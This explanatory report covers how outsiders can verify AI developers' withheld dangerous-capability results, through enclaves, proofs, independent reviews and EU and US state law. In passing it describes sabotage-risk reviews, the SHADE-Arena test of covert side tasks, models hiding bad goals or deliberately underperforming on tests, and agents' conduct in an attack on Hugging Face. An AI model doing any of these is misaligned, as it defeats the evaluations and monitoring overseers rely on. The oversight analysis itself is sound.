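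Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of the overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took 21% to 30% longer with the protection on. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives lower figures of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Even the highest of these figures is far below the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

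The other limit has been model size, since the largest models need many GPUs at once. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* named the lack of multi-GPU support as this technology's central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* was describing systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs.

Trask and colleagues have since tried the approach on a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They tested it on hidden questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety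 institute had used only GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and a test sample of five rows.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact passages as long as software confirms that those passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

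They couldn't fully apply this in the Gemini trial, because rewriting Google's software to use only open operations would have been too much work. AVERI accepted that the evaluators could not inspect all the code. Using an enclave also means assuming that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The trial is good evidence that two organizations can work this way when they broadly trust each other. Someone who suspected Google of cheating would want a different company to host the enclave and check the attestation.

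Trask and colleagues published no scores from the trial, so it hasn't yet produced a verified result the public can use. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

Enclaves can also fail if somebody breaks the chip's protections, as researchers have done several times. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the chips could leak the model or the questions.

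The main advantage of an enclave for testing dangerous capabilities is that a developer could put a helpful-only or unreleased model inside it and let outsiders run their own tests without giving them the weights.

### Testing the released model

Anyone with an account can test a released model without special hardware or the developer's help. Such testing works best for refuting a claim that a model can't do something. If a company reports that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack and an outsider repeatedly gets it to succeed, the claim was wrong, whatever the company's withheld report contains. An outsider's failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the outsider may have used worse prompts or tools.

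If an outside tester's score differs from the developer's, that doesn't show that the developer lied. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Because such disagreement is common, a critic has to show that the two tests used similar settings before accusing anyone of falsifying a score. The critic often can't show this if the developer withholds its settings.

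Outsiders also can't be sure which model they are testing. Song lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers, such as sending requests to a smaller model when servers are busy, lowering the numerical precision or cutting the time a model spends reasoning. Any of these could lower the score an outsider measures. FlashProve could in principle rule out a switch of models, and Anthropic lists this as a use for it, but Ticong reports that the company hasn't announced plans to build it into its commercial Claude services.

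The most important results often come from helpful-only or unreleased models, which outsiders can't use. An outsider who puts the same questions to the released version may get only refusals. Trying to get around the refusals may trigger classifiers that block the answer, and the company may close the account.

Models with public weights are the exception, because outsiders can retrain them to stop refusing and so make their own helpful-only versions. Outsiders still can't repeat a private test without its questions, but they can build a similar one and try to get the model's best performance on it.

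### What the methods leave unproved

| Method | Report fixed at the stated time? | This model tested? | Score correct? | All tests reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment or Merkle tree | Yes, if the fingerprint is in a log the developer can't edit | No | No | No |
| Random re-running | Only with a commitment | Yes, if the reviewer can match the weights to a published hash | Probably, allowing for variable answers | No |
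| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with a dated, public hash | Yes, but usually a whole-number version | Yes, for the prompts used | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes, with a public log | Yes, for the weights in the enclave | Yes, if the chip, software and host are trustworthy | No |
| Testing the released model | No | Only the released version | Can refute a low score but can't confirm it | No |

A correct score can still badly understate what a model can do. In the invented 100-question test, suppose the model gets 40 right with a plain prompt but would get 65 with a search tool. Re-running the test as the developer ran it, a zero-knowledge proof, or an enclave would each confirm the 40. They would also confirm the score of a model that was deliberately performing badly, since it did give those answers.

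Nobody can prove that a developer used the best possible prompt, but the developer could let outside teams try to beat its score inside an enclave, with a fixed budget and any tools they chose. If several skilled teams failed, the low score would be much more believable. If one of them got 65, the developer would need to revise its verdict, even though its original report was accurate.

Omitted tests are even harder to detect. A developer could record every evaluation in a log where each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that deleting an entry would break the chain. But this covers only the tests that the developer enters in the log. The developer could run a trial version elsewhere, see an alarming score, and change the test before the official run. Monitoring the company's computers probably wouldn't reveal this, because a 100-question test uses very little computing power compared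 with the company's ordinary work.

An outside body can solve part of the problem by deciding in advance which tests a developer must run, and on which versions of the model. The developer can then prove that it completed the list, and any missing test will be obvious. It still can't prove that it ran nothing else. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, which they consider not yet technically or organizationally feasible. For now, outsiders are most likely to learn of an unreported test from an employee who knows about it, or from a reviewer who can question staff and search the company's records.

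## Whether independent reviewers can vouch for what the public cannot see

When a reviewer examines a company's confidential records, the public has to take the reviewer's word for what they contain, and the reviewer may not be free to say everything. The value of a published review therefore depends on what the reviewers could examine, who could change their text, and whether readers can tell if someone did.

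### From confidential evidence to a public verdict

METR described the process in unusual detail in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that help to bring about a later catastrophe. The review went roughly like this:

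1. Scope: METR examined Anthropic's claims about nine ways in which sabotage could happen. Help with biological weapons was outside the report's scope.
2. Access: Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft internal critique of it, sample test data and interviews with key employees.
3. Testing: METR had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that the argument relied on, followed up on some of the answers, and drew on its own earlier measurements of the models.
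4. Draft: An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones.
5. Developer's comments: Anthropic supplied more evidence and revised its report. The final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.
6. Redaction: METR compared the full report with the public version and judged the cuts.
7. Publication: METR published its conclusions, its remaining disagreements and the blank checklist, but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to it.

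The drop from six significant issues to three could mean that Anthropic fixed real problems or that it persuaded METR not to raise them. METR says the published report addressed many of its earlier points. Because METR gave both counts, readers at least know that the comments changed the review.

Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small, each marked where it occurred in the public version, and justified on balance. They mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models.

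Some of the hidden material did matter to METR's conclusions, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR asked Anthropic to summarize this material, and the public version then disclosed that METR had seen such an estimate. Readers still can't check the number and know only that it exists and that an outside organization thought it supported the conclusion. A reviewer can't offer much more than that while the figure stays secret.

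### METR's later reviews of Anthropic

In March 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of a revision it received on 3 March. METR recommended the review of the February version because Anthropic had submitted that version first. Publishing both reviews is a simple way to keep a record of what the reviewer first found after a developer corrects its report.

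METR again saw the unredacted text, and this time it judged five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of those contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. METR accepted all five redactions, but said Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

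The same review revealed a problem with Anthropic's published result for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic's own documents gave readers no reason to doubt the result, but the company told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR published this, and added that it now considered it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

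METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the company's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from its tests, and it objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR also admitted that its confidence came partly from weeks of use without a major incident. A reviewer assessing a model before release wouldn't have that evidence.

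METR didn't assess whether Anthropic's report should have included everything the company said privately, so its verdict on the redactions doesn't cover results that Anthropic never wrote up.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR drew on evidence from the March review, including the five redacted passages, but this time Anthropic made no specific redaction requests for it to rule on. METR has since reviewed the August Risk Report's sections on misalignment and automated research, in reviews dated 20 October and 5 November.

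All these reviews concern a model's own misbehaviour or its ability to do AI research. They are good evidence that confidential review can work, but they don't verify any biology score that Anthropic has withheld.

### What a reviewer's statement lets the public conclude

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure.

| Level | What the reviewer publishes | What the public can conclude |
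|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place |
| Statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | That someone looked, but not what they found |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | What the reviewer thinks, and roughly how much the reviewer could see |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Whether the published evidence supports the findings |

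If a developer used the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn that a review had taken place. Some contracts don't guarantee even that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had to approve the text. But any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

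The level of disclosure says little about how thorough the review was. For that, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length and access | What a favourable result supports | What the reviewers could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
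| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | A sample of the company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major training run or misrepresented its risks | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
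| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Even a fairly small hidden run would have come to light | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The difference between the two lower levels matters most for withheld results. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors used a model for three weeks and "found no evidence" that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is a new test of the model and does not show whether the company's unpublished results are accurate. In their AAL-2 example, the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to be able to detect when a company has selected its favourable results.

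By their very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A company developing a leading model could easily afford either. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

Readers need to know both how thorough a review was and how much detail was published, because one doesn't determine the other. A detailed AAL-1 report would let them check the reviewers' reasoning, but a two-page AAL-2 summary might be better evidence that a withheld score was correct.

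### Two engagements at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026. They investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate pilot, they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The table draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and accounts by Charnock and colleagues, Reuters and CNA.

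| | Hugging Face investigation | Pilot review of the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days over three visits | 21 July to 11 August |
| Reviewers | Two from METR and one from Redwood | One from each |
| Access | Agents' transcripts; no direct access to infrastructure data and no chance to question the model involved | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; escorted, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site |
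| What OpenAI could redact | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Sensitive information |
| What became public | A detailed report on 26 August | A broad summary on 22 October; OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| Could the reviewers disclose redactions? | Yes, and they did so in general terms | Not independently |

The first investigation began as a two-day visit. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If the contract had limited them to two days, they would have had to write their report from incomplete evidence.

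OpenAI also had some influence over what counted as the incident, and a developer that sets a review's dates can leave out relevant events without redacting anything. In a post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, says OpenAI defined the scope as 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) lists dates in scope going back to 26 June, so the reviewers may have been able to look at earlier events too.

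On the first page, METR and Redwood assure readers that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is valuable because it clearly obliges the reviewers to disclose when a redaction was important to their conclusions, without revealing what OpenAI cut.

Readers of the pilot summary have no such assurance. They know that the reviewers found new problems and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for not publishing all 61 pages about a system it was still using. But it is hard to see how an attacker could benefit from learning whether the summary left out anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

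### The dispute over editorial control

Developers have been editing reviewers' work for some time. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review that kind of report, because METR hadn't intended it as formal oversight.

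By autumn 2026 the companies were presenting outside review as closer to formal oversight. Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters gave a different account of the negotiations. Two people familiar with them said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account.

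Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

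Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, and the September promise apparently doesn't yet extend to new firms. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, a British AI company owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said the details of what evaluators could see and how they would report weren't settled. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, the first test of Amodei's promise could be a report that needs Anthropic's approval.

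OpenAI's reply seems to conflict with its pilot, in which reviewers couldn't independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its terms since the summer. It could show this by letting METR and Redwood add a sentence to their summary saying whether any redaction was important.

The companies say they worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. But editing a report doesn't prevent theft or stop an evaluator from talking privately to a competitor. Escorting evaluators and having them work on company laptops address those risks more directly.

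Another proposal in the talks would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks but also tie up scarce experts and make it harder for one team to compare companies.

The main difficulty is that the same information, such as details of a model's training, can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. One of Reuters' sources said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Amodei's rule against cutting findings merely because they are unfavourable would still let a company redact material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party. According to Reuters, some existing contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which would let the company block publication in a dispute over what to redact.

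An invented example shows how a veto affects a favourable report. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a withheld result hides a serious problem. Reviewers would find such a problem 70% of the time and would never report one that isn't there.

- If the reviewers publish whatever they find, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious problem to (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%.
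- If the developer can cut half of the bad findings without leaving a trace, 65% of the serious problems end in a report that looks clean. The chance after a clean report is then about 14%.
- If the developer can cut every bad finding, the chance stays at 20%, and readers have learned nothing.

If a developer can silently withdraw from a review but can't edit it, a clean report is still just as reassuring. But bad reviews disappear, and readers can't tell a company that withdrew from one that never invited reviewers. A company with an honest, favourable review should want neither power, because editing gives readers a reason to doubt that review, and silent withdrawal lets its rivals hide bad ones.

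In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher. They ask for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The request for protection suggests that some of them fear a company could punish a reviewer even if it had no right to edit the findings.

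### Choosing, paying and inviting back the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a company that invites reviewers case by case may do so mainly when it expects good news. It could also favour reviewers who were easy to work with last time. thezvi noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the Risk Report but hadn't used it. A request from the trust would be a modest improvement, since the managers under review would not decide whether the review took place.

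Staufer and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 evaluation reports they scored gave no information about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The 17 included all three reports from METR and all three from the UK's AI safety institute, so outside testers were no better than developers at disclosing this.

METR and Redwood wrote in the Hugging Face report that they "did not take payment from OpenAI", as quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR can afford to turn down a fee because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but a commercial reviewer needs income from fees. Other professions often start to question a firm's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit may be too strict for AI because there are so few leading developers to audit. They want payment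 never to depend on the findings, and for AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

Even a reviewer who takes no fee depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood came close to confirming this when they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

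This is a real weakness, and they were honest to disclose it. A finding can keep its substance and still have less effect because it appears on page 30 in milder words. Readers can't measure that loss from the final text.

METR's record with Anthropic, however, is some evidence that criticism doesn't end a reviewer's relationship with a company. In March 2026 METR published significant objections to Anthropic's reasoning, and Anthropic kept giving it access. But METR has so far agreed with the overall conclusion of both sabotage reports it reviewed. A harder test will come when a reviewer tells the public that a model is too dangerous for the company's planned use.

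### What financial auditors publish

Developers and their critics both cite financial audit as a model for confidential review. When a listed company publishes its annual accounts, the auditor publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors rely on this opinion even though the auditor's working papers, which record the samples it tested and the questions it asked, stay private.

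Financial auditing works, though imperfectly, because of rules that AI reviewers mostly lack. An auditor's opinion takes one of a few standard forms, so readers can tell a clean opinion from a warning. If the company won't provide enough evidence, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors' work and can see their private papers. When a listed American company changes its auditor, the law requires it to announce the change within four business days, disclose any recent disagreements, and publish a letter in which the outgoing auditor says whether the company's account is right.

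The comparison also fails for withheld results, because only the working papers are secret in a financial audit. The accounts are public, and investors can compare them with last year's or a competitor's. A developer that withholds its biology results and publishes only a reviewer's approval is like a company that publishes its auditor's opinion but doesn't let shareholders read the accounts.

The analogy with financial auditing supports publishing more than many developers do. The tests' names, the scores and the verdict correspond to the published accounts, while the questions, transcripts and elicitation methods correspond to the auditor's working papers and could stay with the reviewer. For sensitive parts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair, with an arbitrator or standard-setting body to settle disputes over redactions.

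Accountants also have detailed rules for what a company must count and how, but AI reviewers have no comparable rules for what score makes a biology risk "low". Two competent reviewers with the same evidence might therefore disagree. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone measures this, a reviewer's factual statements, such as that a sample of tests gave the same scores, deserve more weight than its overall rating of the risk.

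### Contract terms that would make a review credible

Most of these problems come from the agreement that the two sides sign before the work starts, and outsiders seldom see it. A credible agreement would include terms like these:

- Reviewers choose their own methods and can widen the scope when they find something unexpected. If the developer refuses them access, the report says so.
- The developer has a fixed period in which to correct factual errors and to request redactions for a short list of reasons. It has no right to approve the text.
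- The report marks each redaction, and the reviewers can say whether any of them affects a conclusion. An outside arbitrator settles disagreements.
- Both sides announce the review when it begins. If the developer ends it early, the reviewers can disclose that and publish what they have found, subject to the same limits on sensitive material.
- The fee is public and doesn't depend on the findings. Access lasts for an agreed term, and the developer can end it only for misconduct such as a leak.
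- Reviewers have legal protection for work within the agreed scope, and can take a serious unresolved problem to the company's board or a government body.

The developer should also publish the agreement, with any security details removed, so that readers can check whether the reviewers were free to report bad news.

Access for a fixed term would probably be the hardest to negotiate, since it removes the developer's main source of influence. Letting reviewers disclose important redactions should be the easiest, because OpenAI says it already allows this and Anthropic has asked METR to do it. If a company refused even that, readers would have reason to discount the review.

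With these terms in place, reviewers could make quite a strong statement about a withheld biology result. They might report that the developer committed to its answers on a certain date, and that they then picked 60 of those answers at random, repeated the tests on the released model and found that the success rates matched. They might add that they compared the developer's list of biology tests with its computing records and asked the staff who ran the tests whether any were missing. They might also report that the developer redacted two passages, neither of which affected these findings. The public would still be trusting the reviewers' competence, and an employee could have lied to them about a missing test. But each claim would be specific enough for a later reviewer, a regulator or a whistleblower to disprove if it were false.

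## What the law makes public and what only regulators see

A contracted reviewer sees only what the developer agrees to show, but a regulator can have a legal right to the records and the power to fine a company that lies about them. The European Union and California already have rules that cover dangerous-capability results, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU rules give a regulator nearly everything and the public very little. California's rules give the public a summary but don't routinely give the state the underlying results.

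### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and document the work. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details one way to show compliance. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

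Signatories write what the code calls a Model Report. Unlike the public model reports discussed so far, it goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It has to include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's large-scale risks
- how the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities, with human baselines where they apply
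- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had

This is close to what McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to publish, and it covers results with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues wanted. But companies only have to give it to the regulator.

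The company gives the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it, not to protect commercial secrets. The company can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report straight away. The interim report has to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office sees those results. The company keeps a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least 10 years after release.

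Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require the company to mark what it removed. If a model is considered at least as safe as a suitable reference model, the company doesn't have to publish a summary.

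Outside testers may tell the public more. After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These terms are considerably better than those METR and Redwood had with OpenAI, which could redact their work. But the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

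The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU amendments to the Act, in force since 27 July, postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and simplify documentation for smaller companies. High-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, are a separate category from general-purpose models, and the Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models a week later.

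### California

California's law, which has applied since January 2026, is firmer than the EU code about what developers must publish and when. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, either in the system card or elsewhere. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 set no such deadline.

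The law's definition of deployment would also have mattered in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to a few selected customers therefore seems to count as deployment, but a company could argue that its early partners were mainly testing the model.

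Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

These rules have a large gap because the law requires only a summary. A developer that leaves a score out of its summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission, and the five-year rule doesn't clearly apply. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best reporting practice but doesn't require it.

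Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request.

Late changes to the bill removed these internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. One draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them.

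California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that all frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports, and that the largest will also have to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the original version, the public would have seen a redacted safety protocol and the attorney general could have read the full text. Under the final version, developers instead send their safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After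 Last-Minute Negotiations*. Receiving those reports doesn't by itself give the office a right to the unredacted text, but the office can make rules to implement the law and could use them to clarify what developers must hand over.

Illinois followed on 7 July with Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, so the grounds for redaction are probably similar in all three. Its main addition is that developers with revenue above $500 million must have an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states has a comparable requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets requirements for the auditor's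 access and for publishing the results.

The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York lack a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks, and that Illinois is trying to add one. The Illinois audit is an improvement, but the company writes much of the standard it has to meet. An auditor should notice if a company skips a virology test that its framework specifies for every new model, but a short quiz might satisfy a framework that promises only to "assess biological risk". An auditor could also confirm that the company followed its procedure without establishing that the score was right. Because audits are annual, some will cover models that the company has already replaced.

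| Rules | What the developer must publish | Accepted reasons for cuts | Who gets more than the public | How long records last | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | High-level summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Protecting safeguards; commercial sensitivity | AI Office, almost always unredacted | At least 10 years after release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
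| California | Safety framework; summary of assessments and results | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | State emergency office, but only on internal use and incidents | 5 years for redacted information | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report | Probably close to California's | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably close to California's | $1 million per violation, though some summaries give $3 million for repeats |
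| Illinois, from 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report; audit results in some form | Probably close to California's | Independent auditor, from 2028; state agency, on internal use and incidents | Audit report: life of the model plus 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York penalty in the table comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Illinois retention period from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

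Federal rules could eventually replace some of the Illinois duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, including any on independent audits, and that complying with them could satisfy the state law. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 would be a poor candidate for designation because it is voluntary and, although it provides for an outside auditor, doesn't specify how to conduct reviews.

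### One biology result under two laws

Suppose a large developer gives a helpful-only version of its new model 100 private questions about laboratory work with viruses. The model gets 65 right, above the danger threshold of 60 the company set in advance. Four of its answers explain how to get past a step where most novices fail. The company adds safeguards, releases the model in Europe and California, and decides the result is too sensitive to publish.

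If the company has signed the EU code, it has to give the AI Office the score, the method and a comparison with human experts. Five randomly chosen answers would have only about a 19% chance of including any of the four dangerous ones. But the code also requires the company to supply any model output that materially affects the understanding of the risk, so the AI Office should get those four as well. The company can send them through a secure channel, and *Article 78* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive. The public summary might disclose only that the model reached a biology threshold and that the company responded with safeguards.

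In California, the company has to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by release day. A sentence giving the verdict and the safeguards might satisfy the law. The company wouldn't have to publish the number 65 or give it to the state. The confidential summaries it sends to the emergency office concern risks from its own use of its models, so they might not include a test of what customers or criminals could do with them.

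| Part of the result | AI Office | California officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reached the threshold | Yes | Yes, from the public summary | Yes, because of California's law |
| The score of 65 | Yes | Not routinely | Only if the developer chooses |
| How testers elicited the answers | Yes | Not routinely | Only if the developer chooses |
| The four dangerous answers | Yes | Not routinely | No |

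If the company instead stated publicly that its tests had found no significant help with biological weapons, it would probably break California's ban on misleading statements. It might reply that the four answers contained only information already publicly available in a substantially similar form, which the law excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk. Someone would have to read the answers to judge that defence, and California doesn't routinely receive them.

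Sending the dangerous answers to the AI Office creates a small risk, because each additional copy could leak. The company could reduce this risk by letting officials read the answers on the company's secure computers, if the AI Office accepted that as secure enough.

### Can a regulator tell whether a report is true?

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include ordering corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Article 91*, as published on the Commission's website, also lets it demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

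Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or by other technical means, ask for source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests.

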